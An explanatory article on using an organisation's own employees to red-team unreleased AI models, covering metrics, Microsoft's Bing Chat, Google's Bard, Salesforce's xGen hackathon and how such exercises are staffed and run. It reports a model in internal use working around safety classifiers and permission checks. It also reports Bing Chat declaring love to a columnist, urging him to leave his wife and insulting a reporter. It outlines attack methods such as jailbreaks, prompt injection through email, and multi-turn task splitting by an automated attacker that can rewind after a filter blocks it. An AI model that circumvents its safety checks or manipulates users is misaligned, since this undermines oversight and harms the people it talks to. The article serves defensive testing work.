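# Employees from across an organisation as red teamers of unreleased AI models

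## What employee red teaming is and when it happens

In employee red teaming, an organisation asks its own staff to try to make an AI model fail before the public can use it. The organisation may be the laboratory that trained the model or a company building a product on a model it licenses. The red teamers usually have another main job, such as lawyer, security engineer, linguist or press officer.

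Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the fault. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* defines it for AI as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its definition covers the data, infrastructure and application around a model as well as the model's answers. That breadth is sensible because some faults exist only in the finished product.

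The term "red team" comes from American military war games during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side and tried to beat the American plan. Computer security adopted the practice. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a red team in that field emulates realistic attacks to find vulnerabilities and learn about an adversary's capabilities and goals. The meaning widened in about 2022, when developers began applying the term to language models. A language model can do harm without anyone breaking into it, by giving dangerous advice to someone who asked an ordinary question, so people with no background in security can be useful testers.

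Testers usually start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what result. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes one threat model in which a novice gets help with a known biological threat, and another in which an expert gets help modifying one. Testers need a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of a field in which the model could do harm, to judge whether an answer would help either person.

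Testers report findings, which are recorded and reproducible instances of a model or system failing. Triage means sorting these findings by validity, novelty and severity to decide what to fix first. Many findings are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 treats it as more worrying because an attacker who has one does not have to start over for each task.

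The most common measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, a model would withstand all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model with a 1% attack success rate would withstand 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which lowers the model's chances further. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful against an adaptive attacker only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

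Threat coverage is the share of the relevant ways a model can fail that a test has found, weighted by importance where possible. It differs from success rate, since a thousand attacks on one weakness can yield a high success rate and almost no coverage. It is also much harder to calculate, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail.

### Five kinds of testing

Companies use "red teaming" loosely for several activities that differ in who does them, for how long and with what access.

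| Activity | Who does it | For how long | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing red team | A permanent internal group whose job is to attack the organisation's own systems | All year, across products | Broad, often including internal systems |
| Employees recruited for one exercise | Staff from several departments, most with other main jobs | A session, or repeated sessions over some weeks | A version of the model or product that the organisers set up for the exercise |
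| Dogfooding | Staff who use the unreleased product for their ordinary work | Until release, and often after it | Roughly what a customer would have |
| Outside experts | Contractors, academics, government institutes | An agreed number of hours or days | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Automated attack models | An AI model that researchers direct | As long as the computing budget lasts | Direct connection to the target, often with the power to rewind |

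People most often mistake dogfooding for employee red teaming, since both involve staff using an unreleased model. They differ in intent. Anthropic's engineers used its newest model for large software migrations before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but an engineer doing a migration wants the model to work, while a red teamer is looking for ways it fails.

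Ordinary use can still expose faults that a deliberate attacker would miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and some even rarer incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure based on monitoring, not staff reports. At that rate, someone who sent 200 ordinary requests would have less than a 2% chance of encountering one.

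Outside red teaming ranges from long work by a few specialists to crowd red teaming, in which many people each test for a short time. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists, who worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that covers the public service, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A public contest on safeguards like those of Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts from outsiders, which Anthropic equates to something like 1,000 hours of effort, or roughly half a minute an attempt. "Crowd" describes how the organisers divide the time, so a company could run a crowd exercise entirely with its own employees.

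Human and automated attackers are hard to compare because their access can differ. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind a conversation after a filter blocked it, which the outsiders in that contest could not do, and it had up to 400 turns to break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Automated attackers also work on a scale that no staff exercise approaches. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

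### From checkpoint to release candidate

What these testers can learn depends on which version of the model they have. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and published results for several versions of it, which makes it a convenient example.

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots. An early checkpoint has absorbed a great deal of text but has had little or no training in how to treat a user. Testing it can give an early indication of what the model knows but cannot show how the finished assistant will behave. The meaning of "raw" depends on who is speaking. When Microsoft's staff tested the "raw" GPT-4, they had OpenAI's model without Microsoft's additions.

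Developers also keep a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to find out whether a model *could* assist with something dangerous, because a refusal would hide that ability. In an automated test of political influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of the model behind Fable 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Testers at this stage can find dangerous abilities, but they can't measure the strength of safeguards that the helpful-only model lacks.

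Developers then add mitigations, which are measures to reduce harm, such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. Once the model has learned to refuse, testers can check whether it refuses the right things and keeps refusing through a long conversation. In machine-graded tests without any product instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests, almost two percentage points below the company's previous release. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical details.

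Filters are separate from this trained behaviour. For its larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway, scans of certain conversations, and systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Each layer needs its own kind of test, and an employee who asks a single question doesn't test the systems that compare many conversations.

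The release candidate is the version the developer intends to ship, with its final weights, its filters and its system prompt, the standing instructions a product places before every conversation. A fault found at an earlier stage may seem to disappear here. With a near-final system prompt on Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that graders judged appropriate throughout rose from 60% (± 14) to 94% (± 7). Those figures come from an automated test in which a Claude model played the user, following specifications from Anthropic's policy staff.

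Both conditions used the same weights, and neither included the production filters. The system prompt had suppressed the fault without removing it from the model. A company that builds on the model with its own system prompt can therefore encounter the same fault. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic urges such developers to add safeguards to their system prompts.

A product can also have faults that the bare model lacks. The same system prompt that made Fable 5.1 safer raised its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from zero to 0.34%. In Mythos 5, the sibling of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, Anthropic found that the visible summaries of the model's reasoning sometimes contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly withheld. A tester who read only the answers would have missed this. When a filter on Fable 5 is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older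 model answers instead and the app notifies the user, so a tester has to record which model gave each answer.

A new filter does not always stop an old attack. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, took five days to adapt an attack from an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards to the launch configuration. Findings from early checkpoints are therefore worth keeping. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions regression testing, which means rerunning previously discovered jailbreaks on the new model.

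### Why developers turn to their own staff

Organisations use employees as red teamers largely because it is convenient. Employees are already bound by confidentiality terms, and a manager can reach them in an afternoon. Giving outsiders access takes longer. A private contest on Fable 5 received only about 2,000 submissions, which Anthropic attributes partly to its identity checks and partly to the contest's short run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was still testing the model's cyber safeguards on the day of release, after what it called "a compressed testing window".

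Staff also know the product. A support engineer knows which settings customers get wrong, and a policy specialist knows which rules are vague. Staff can also see material that most outsiders cannot. OpenAI's internal report on its safeguards contains details that could help attackers, and the company publishes only a summary. However, OpenAI has shown some unpublished biological scenarios to trusted third parties. Employees' access can also be limited. Before making GPT-6 Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access controls and imposed a period of restricted use.

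Employee red teamers share an employer, and often training and a city, so they may also share blind spots. Each added tester also increases insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access leaks information or misuses that access, deliberately or by mistake. The findings may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

### What developers disclose

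The passages on jailbreak testing in recent system cards contain little information about how often companies run such exercises or who takes part. Even the phrase "internal red teaming" does not always mean testing by employees. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic's section titled "Internal red-teaming" is about the automated attacker with its 400 turns. The company mentions "manual testing" of the same safeguards but does not say who the testers were or how many there were. In the corresponding section for Fable 5.1, the attacker is again a model, which Anthropic prompts to simulate a human red teamer.

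OpenAI is less clear about whether its employees took part. It tested the robustness of both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with attack strategies "derived from internal red-teaming exercises", but doesn't specify in either passage whether people or models took part in those exercises. Elsewhere it refers to "adversarial human red-teaming" of Astra, which shows that humans were involved but not who employed them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI credits "expert humans and external testers", which suggests that some of the expert humans were staff, though it doesn't say so.

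The clearest staff role in these documents belongs to Anthropic's internal policy experts, who write the specifications for simulated users and then read the transcripts. With Fable 5.1, they noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This is expert work by employees, but it is closer to designing and marking a test than to attacking a system. For Fable 5.2, the November successor, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the system card on behaviour during pilot use, which again is evidence from use and not from a staff exercise.

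All this concerns two developers and does not show what Google, Meta or xAI disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's case study of Microsoft's work on GPT-4 and Bing Chat is older but describes an employee exercise more specifically, with headcounts and the participants' professions.

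## Choosing and recruiting the employees

Microsoft had GPT-4 for months before the public did and was building a new version of its Bing search engine around the model. Its staff looked for faults in two rounds, first in the model and then in Bing Chat, the resulting chatbot.

### Microsoft's two rounds

The work began in the summer of 2022 with a quick internal review of GPT-4, which Hanna Wallach, a research manager at Microsoft, described in a Microsoft Research podcast. The reviewers were researchers and applied scientists who specialised in responsible AI, Microsoft's name for its work on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy. They found GPT-4 more fluent than GPT-3 and better at reasoning, but it had many of the older model's risks and some new ones. Their concerns included stereotyping, invented facts and highly persuasive text. They also worried about how quickly the model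 could pull together scientific knowledge, which would help researchers but might also help attackers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a broader group of more than 20 specialists from across Microsoft then probed the raw model. They had backgrounds in law, policy, engineering, research, security and responsible AI. The organisers kept the exercise open-ended to find as many ways the model could fail as possible. They also gave a few national security experts access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field. The Forum does not say whether these experts worked for Microsoft. Interviews suit experts with rare knowledge and little time, but they produce opinions about risk more than reproducible findings.

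The published dates don't quite agree. The Forum says Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022, but Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the first red teaming, done jointly with OpenAI, to late summer of that year. The summer review and the 20-person exercise may therefore overlap.

In the second round, more than 50 specialists from across the company tested Bing Chat with Microsoft's mitigations in place. Each week the organisers chose priority features and risk areas, and the testers attacked those and wrote up their findings for the teams responsible for measuring and reducing harm, which then used them. This round had clearer targets because the first had produced a list of risks, but the testers still found a series of new risks, and the organisers changed their priorities to investigate them. The Forum doesn't report the hours spent or the number of findings for either round, so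 readers can't work out how much each extra tester contributed.

Microsoft has explained that its red teaming of Bing covered both attacks and harmful content that regular users might run into, and separate "non-adversarial stress-testers" tried out the new features. On paper, the exercise included a wide range of professions and covered both hostile and ordinary use.

### What happened after the launch

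Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of the public. A week later, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, received messages from the chatbot declaring love for him and advising him to leave his wife. The conversation lasted two hours, according to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). An Associated Press reporter received a string of insults and was compared to Hitler, according to *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Has Been Saying Some 'Crazy And Unhinged Things'*, an NPR report republished by LAist.

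In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft traced the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions. Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. People also used the chatbot for social entertainment, which Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision". In a second post under the same title, Microsoft set limits of five turns per chat and 50 turns per day. Within days it raised them to six and 60, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

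Microsoft's executives argued that internal testing could not have found the problem. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long personal conversations and that only a handful of a very large number of conversations had gone badly. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering, told an interviewer for CTech's *Bird's eye view* that her colleagues had worked on the technology for a long time but only contact with users had tested it fully.

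This defence is only partly convincing. By Microsoft's own count, about 1% of public chats ran to 50 messages or more. If 50 employees had each held ten chats of the lengths that the public chose, about five of those 500 chats would have been that long. Those five might not have turned hostile, and Roose admitted to pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone. A staff exercise could still easily have included long chats, but a lawyer or security engineer with a priority feature to test each week has little reason to spend two hours talking to a chatbot about their marriage.

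Microsoft had also received a warning from a user in India, where it had been testing a chat feature on earlier models since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 she complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) found that the support representative who replied did not seem to know what the post was about. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of web services, first claimed that there had been no such negative feedback and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The complaint gave the organisers a reason, eleven weeks before launch, to assign someone to test long and emotional conversations. It does not prove that Microsoft knew how the launch version would behave, because it came from a member of the public and may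 have concerned a weaker model.

The Decoder thought it odd that Microsoft later presented Bing Chat as an example of extensive red teaming. That seems a little harsh, since the testers did find new risks before launch, and a public failure doesn't show how many others they prevented. The public accounts do not list the new risks, so a tester may even have reported the hostile behaviour, and someone may have judged it minor.

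### From a threat model to a staffing list

A list of harms and uses might have exposed the gap in the Bing exercise, which a list of departments would not have done. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests pairing each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that OpenAI's internal teams set the first priorities because they know most about what the model can do. Outside experts refine or widen those priorities, which then guide whom OpenAI recruits.

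OpenAI developed a method for choosing outside red teamers that also works for employees. The organiser lists each harm, the knowledge needed to provoke it and the knowledge needed to judge it. Often, different people have these two kinds of knowledge. A skilled jailbreaker may get a long answer about chemistry but be unable to tell whether it is correct, while a chemist who could tell may never get past the model's first refusal. The organiser then looks for staff with each kind of knowledge and records what is missing.

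In this invented example, a software company with 400 employees is about to release an assistant for small businesses in the United States and India. The assistant reads the owner's email, drafts replies in English and Hindi, and answers questions about hiring and staff.

| Harm | Knowledge to provoke it | Knowledge to judge it | Who has it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email cause a leak of customer records | Attacks on software that reads untrusted text | Privacy law | Two security engineers, one privacy lawyer | None |
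| An owner gets wrong advice about dismissing someone | How owners describe such problems | Employment law in both countries | Support agents, one American employment lawyer | Indian employment law |
| The assistant ranks job applicants unfairly | How recruiters phrase requests | Discrimination law, first-hand experience of unfair hiring | Recruiters, the employment lawyer, some volunteers | Nobody who knows how a surname can signal caste |
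| A customer gets an insulting reply in Hindi | Everyday Hindi, including slang and Hindi in Latin letters | The same, plus a feel for regional manners | Three engineers | All three grew up in Delhi |
| Someone gets help with a biological threat | Jailbreaking and some biology | Professional biosecurity knowledge | A security engineer, for the jailbreaking only | A biosecurity expert |
| A long personal conversation turns hostile or manipulative | Patience and a free afternoon | Clinical psychology | Almost anyone, for the conversation only | A clinician |

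The last column is the most useful. For each gap, the company can bring in an outsider, narrow the product (for example, by leaving Hindi out of the first release) or accept that the harm will go untested. For the biological threat, a company that licenses its model might rely on the developer's own tests, provided it checks that they covered the version and safeguards it is shipping. Adding 20 more engineers would not close any of the five gaps unless one of them had the missing knowledge.

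The list also depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. The list can also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people need more knowledge to judge an answer as models become more capable, so an employee with a chemistry degree might have been able to judge GPT-4's answers but not those of its successors.

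### Three ways to recruit

The obvious way to fill a list like this is to select people by hand. This seems to be how Microsoft formed its 20-person group and how OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts for GPT-4, whom it chose for their research or experience. Hand selection is the only reliable way to fill a row that needs rare knowledge, but organisers choose people they have heard of, who may well think as they do.

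One way to recruit employees is an open call for volunteers. Salesforce, for instance, included employees in hackathons and bug bounties after staff said they wanted to be more involved. Google used volunteers on a large scale years before it had a public chatbot. Its head of product inclusion, Annie Jean-Baptiste, told Cheddar that about 2,000 employees, known as Inclusion Champions, volunteered to try products before launch. The programme covered 11 dimensions of diversity, including race, gender, age and ability.

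Google's staff tried to break its voice assistant before launch and helped draw up a list of words to exclude. In a post quoted by Digital Trends, Jean-Baptiste wrote that because of this work, less than 0.0002% of the assistant's daily queries were "marked as offensive". That figure comes from public use, with no comparison to an assistant that employees hadn't tested, so we can't tell from it how much difference they made.

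Open calls are a poor way to find rare knowledge. If one employee in a hundred has it and 50 people volunteer at random, the chance that none of the 50 has it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The company would need roughly 300 volunteers to bring that chance below 5%. Emailing one known expert takes less effort. But an open call can turn up people the organisers didn't know to look for, such as an accountant who jailbreaks chatbots in their spare time.

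Google tried the third method, a request to everyone, in February 2023. Its chatbot Bard had just made a factual error in a public demonstration. In a memo reported by CMSWire, chief executive Sundar Pichai asked employees for two to four hours each to "pressure test Bard and make the product better". Google had more than 170,000 employees at the time, according to BGR's *Google CEO Wants Bard Tests Of Up To 4 Hours From Employees*.

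When Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, Pichai said that about 80,000 employees had tried it (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Google had also invited 10,000 "trusted testers". At the minimum of two hours each, the employees would have spent 160,000 hours on Bard, but the reports do not give the actual hours.

Despite the phrase "pressure test", this was closer to dogfooding than to red teaming, and Pichai called it "an internal dogfood". Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, asked staff to rewrite Bard's poor answers because it "learns best by example". In the same email, quoted in TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI*, he said that taking part would speed up training and test how much traffic the system could bear. Pichai did mention that testers were checking responses for safety,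 but the press accounts don't describe a threat model or any attempt to match employees to harms.

Employees still found serious faults. Futurism, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said one got potentially life-threatening advice about landing a plane or scuba diving. Another described Bard as "worse than useless: please do not launch" in a note that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. SiliconANGLE (2023), also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Google launched it anyway after apparently overruling a risk evaluation. Ordinary questions could expose these faults, and tens of thousands of people asking such questions will find many faults like them. They are much less likely to find faults that take skill or hours of persistence to reach.

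### Who volunteers and who doesn't

Volunteers are rarely a fair sample of a company. If an open call goes to 1,000 engineers and 200 support agents, 10% of the engineers might volunteer but only 2% of the support agents, who work fixed shifts and can't easily leave the phones. The organisers would then get 100 engineers and four support agents. Engineers would make up 96% of the volunteers, compared with 83% of the staff who received the call, and the exercise would miss most of the people who know what confused customers type.

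A request to everyone can also produce a skewed group of participants. BGR thought that Pichai's request sounded mandatory, though he wrote only that he would "appreciate" the help. If the whole workforce received it, as BGR reported, fewer than half took part. Futurism reported that Google asked only about 80,000 people, in which case the response rate is unknown. The press reports don't give the jobs or countries of the 80,000. Organisers who expect this kind of skew can reserve places for people in underrepresented jobs and get managers to release them for a set number of hours.

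Familiarity with the product is another source of skew, because the people who built it are often the keenest to test it and the worst at seeing it as a new user would. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises organisers to recruit both people with an adversarial mindset and ordinary users who were not involved in developing the product.

Organisers also have to decide how much weight to give lived experience, which is what people know from their own lives rather than their profession. In the invented company, an employment lawyer can tell whether a ranking of applicants breaks the law. Someone whom employers have repeatedly turned down because of their name may notice a pattern that is legal but unfair, and will probably think of test cases that the lawyer wouldn't. Neither person can replace the other. Lived experience does not qualify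 anyone to judge a biology protocol, and one person's experience does not represent that of everyone with the same background.

For Bing Chat, Wallach's team adapted its guidelines for human experts so that GPT-4 could label harmful content, and after many revisions the labels agreed with the experts' judgments to an acceptable degree. An article from Microsoft's red team in SC Media therefore goes too far when it argues that only humans can determine whether an output represents a bias. But people had to decide what counted as harm before GPT-4 could apply the guidelines, and an employee's experience is most useful for making that decision.

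Relying on lived experience can also repeatedly burden the same few people. An interviewer for SHOOT asked Jean-Baptiste how companies could avoid leaving this work to Black employees and other underrepresented minorities. She answered that Google was also teaching product managers, engineers and marketers to do it. That spreads the work, but a course doesn't provide the lived experience that made the original testers valuable.

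Language raises similar problems. According to Microsoft, members of its standing red team live around the world and together speak 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. Few companies could assemble that range for a single exercise, and the number of speakers can overstate how well a language is covered. The three Hindi speakers in the invented company share a home city and a profession, so they would probably miss an insult that is obvious in Bihar. Someone who emigrated 20 years ago may speak the language perfectly but not recognise this year's political slang.

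### Training a newcomer

Knowing a lot about a harm does not make someone good at getting a model to produce it. Sarah Bird, by then Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said in Masters of Scale's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI* that she is "just horrible at red teaming" and gets only "rainbows and kittens" from the systems she tries to break. Anthropic's outside biosecurity experts had the same difficulty in 2023, and Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak its models. An organisation can instead pair a domain expert with a skilled attacker, so that neither has to learn the other's skills. Software can also help. Bird does manage to break systems with a Microsoft tool that turns one attack idea into many variants.

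Microsoft's planning guide has a sensible list of what to tell newcomers: the purpose of the round, how to access the product, what kinds of problem to look for, how long to spend, how to record results and whom to ask for help. Organisers who switch people to new harms between rounds to get fresh perspectives should allow time for everyone to learn the new assignment. Microsoft also suggests a shared spreadsheet, partly so that testers can get ideas from each other's examples. But beginners who study the same examples may all try the same tricks, so it might be better to let them work alone for the first hour.

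People who act as ordinary users need a different briefing from the adversarial testers. They have to know how to report a problem, but teaching them to jailbreak would make them less like ordinary users. Microsoft suggests that they may also need less time than the adversarial testers.

### Specialist posts

Some experts are too rare, or too much in demand, to borrow from another department. In 2026, for example, OpenAI was advertising for a full-time expert to lead its biological red teaming. The post, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, calls for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and pays between $158,400 and $320,000 a year, plus equity.

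OpenAI's specialist spends much of the job designing tests and judging other people's results. They write scenarios and success criteria, review reports and identify outside experts to bring in. They also run the company's biological bounty programme, which pays outsiders for findings, and give the final biological-risk review before any award. OpenAI wants an "adversarial mindset", but the specialist needs years of experience mainly to judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm.

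Bird's hiring standard for Microsoft's red team is almost the opposite. When her interviewer asked what background a member needs, she replied, "I don't think you have to have anything", as long as the person is really good at breaking AI systems. The two employers are recruiting for different skills. Employees anywhere in a company can have a talent for provoking failures, and a few hours of trying will reveal it, whereas the ability to judge a biological protocol takes years to acquire and is easier to check on a CV.

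Hiring an expert full time makes sense for a laboratory that tests a new model every few months. A company like the hypothetical one, which needs biosecurity knowledge for only one harm, would do better to pay an outside expert for a few days.

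## Running an exercise, from access to repair

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has published the most detailed account of an employee exercise. *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees attacked a chat model from xGen, the company's family of language models. Many Salesforce teams build research and products on xGen, so a weakness in it could end up in several products. The company's AI research, ethics and offensive security teams ran the exercise over several weeks. Employees took part remotely from around the world or in person in Palo Alto, California.

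The organisers recruited through internal channels for AI discussion, product testing and security. They wanted a range of life experience, but anyone who reads those channels already has some interest in AI, products or security.

An exercise like this has eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | A threat model and a list of harms | A written scope, limits on testers and a definition of success | Nobody defines success until the results arrive |
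| Briefing | The scope, a few examples, a contact person | Testers who know what to try and how to report it | The examples narrow everyone's ideas |
| Access | A checkpoint with its filters and settings | A stable target | The target changes midway, or a filter has the wrong setting |
| Probing | Testers' time and knowledge | Conversations, both successful and unsuccessful | Testers crowd onto the easiest or most entertaining tasks |
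| Recording | Conversations and testers' notes | A searchable log | Testers who copy by hand leave out failed attempts |
| Triage | The log and the definition of success | A ranked list of distinct, confirmed findings | Duplicates and false successes use up the reviewers' time |
| Repair | Findings, each with a suspected cause | A changed model, filter or product | The repair stops only one wording of the attack |
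| Retest | The repaired version, old findings, new variants | An estimate of how often the fault still occurs, and a regression test | The team accepts one good answer as proof |

### Scope, rules and briefing

The organisers first write down what they are testing, which harms matter, what testers may not do and what counts as a success. Researchers often neglect to define success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

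The scope should also state what the product is for. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They were outsiders, but staff responsible for the model's safety judged their reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a policy researcher got the model to give legal advice, some of it wrong. The model's documentation seemed to support every common use of a chatbot, so the judges revised it to exclude legal advice. The revision clarified what the developer promised but did not stop the model from giving such advice.

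Salesforce suggested seven areas of attack. Testers could try to make the model reveal customer data, state falsehoods, disparage Salesforce or another public company, or contradict itself. They could also check whether it would write inefficient code, whether it would do something in another language that it refused to do in English, and whether known prompt injections worked. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions in place of its own.

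This is a sensible list for a company that sells to businesses, but the faults on it range from leaks of customer data, which are serious incidents, to inefficient code, which is usually a nuisance. An overall success rate that counts them equally would be a poor measure of safety, so the organisers need to agree on levels of severity beforehand. They should also give testers invented customer records to hunt for, because a successful test on real records would expose real customers' data.

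Participants will have questions even after a good briefing, and Microsoft advises organisers to be available during testing to help with instructions and access. The DEF CON judges ended up running, in effect, a help desk. Many participants knew how to produce one bad answer but not how to show that a fault was systematic, and several learned how only after talking to the judges. Employees from outside security and research will probably need the same help.

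### A target that stays the same

If the developers replace the model in the second week, a fall in successful attacks could come from the new model or from tired testers. The organisers therefore have to keep the same checkpoint, system prompt, filters, temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) and any tools throughout the exercise. Salesforce describes its target only as "a version" of the xGen chat model and does not say whether that version changed during testing.

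A fixed target can still have the wrong settings. OLMo had a separate filter called WildGuard, and while processing reports, the DEF CON judges discovered that it was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system should have returned a guaranteed refusal, but it asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this setting. Before letting testers in, organisers can avoid this problem by trying a few attacks that the filter should stop.

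Salesforce let testers change the default system prompt, hoping for more creative attacks. Some of the winning attacks did manipulate it, and Salesforce examined whether changing it made attacks more successful. Letting testers change the prompt is realistic for a model that other teams will build on, because those teams will write their own system prompts. It is less realistic for a finished product whose users can't see or edit the prompt. The record therefore has to include which prompt was used.

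### Open exploration and assigned tasks

Microsoft recommends starting with open-ended testing and using a list of the harms found to guide later rounds, as it did with GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Salesforce combined open-ended and guided testing by offering its seven areas as inspiration without requiring anyone to cover them.

Open exploration can leave surprising gaps. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 paid crowdworkers, who received a short list of example topics and few other instructions. The researchers observed no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. They could have suggested such attacks but had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. In informal internal testing, Anthropic also found a type of role-play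 attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. This is a rare public example of internal testers finding something a much larger outside group had missed, though Anthropic did not report how many internal testers were involved.

A list of tasks doesn't guarantee even coverage either. At DEF CON's 2023 event, outsiders tested chatbots on 21 set challenges. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants held 2,350 conversations for the challenge of extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 191 for the one on whether a model overcorrected and so treated minority groups inconsistently. An employer that needs the less popular tasks done has to assign them to particular people and set aside time for them.

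Categories chosen in advance also affect what people notice. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them academics. One defined 22 categories of risk before testing began. Another collected real conversations, then sorted them into six types. The first method makes results easier to compare but can miss unexpected harms, while the second depends more on the judgment of whoever does the sorting. For an employee exercise, it seems best to begin with an open session and then assign tasks to cover its gaps, since staff can return for a second round more easily than a conference crowd can.

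### Single messages and long conversations

Nineteen of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had concentrated on single messages. These are easy to test, because a tester can send the same message 20 times, count the failures and send it again after a repair. But an attacker can hide a harmful purpose by spreading it over several turns. One of the three practitioners who studied longer exchanges found that this could work on a model that refused the direct request. Bing Chat's hostile replies also came mainly from long conversations.

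Salesforce encouraged employees to try long and multi-turn attacks and later compared them with short ones, but it did not publish the comparison. The crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's models mostly lasted one to four turns, so a fault that took 30 turns to appear would hardly ever have shown up in that data.

Long conversations are also harder to repeat. If a tester resends the same 30 messages, the model may answer the third one differently, so that the remaining 27 no longer make sense. The tester can instead restore the saved conversation up to the last message before the failure and generate the next answer many times. This measures how the model behaves once it is in a bad conversation. A person or a simulated user has to start again from the beginning and respond to whatever the model says to find out how often it gets into one.

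### Keeping the record

Salesforce had used spreadsheets in earlier exercises. Participants disliked copying and pasting their prompts, so the organisers built a chat interface for xGen. It needed no coding and automatically logged each session's ID, prompts, responses and feedback. Testers could write in any language and reset the conversation at any time.

Salesforce's testers could also remain anonymous, and most of the unconventional attacks came from those who did. Employees may well hesitate to sign something offensive that a colleague or manager might read. But Salesforce didn't report how many testers chose anonymity, so the result could partly reflect the size of that group. Anonymity also makes triage harder because a reviewer can't ask the tester what they meant, though a code number and a private message box would solve most of that problem.

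A complete log prevents testers from choosing only the evidence that suits them. At DEF CON in 2024, the system recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not present only the model's failures. In several cases, the judges checked the log and found that it contradicted the participant's argument. Calculating an attack success rate also requires a record of the failed attempts.

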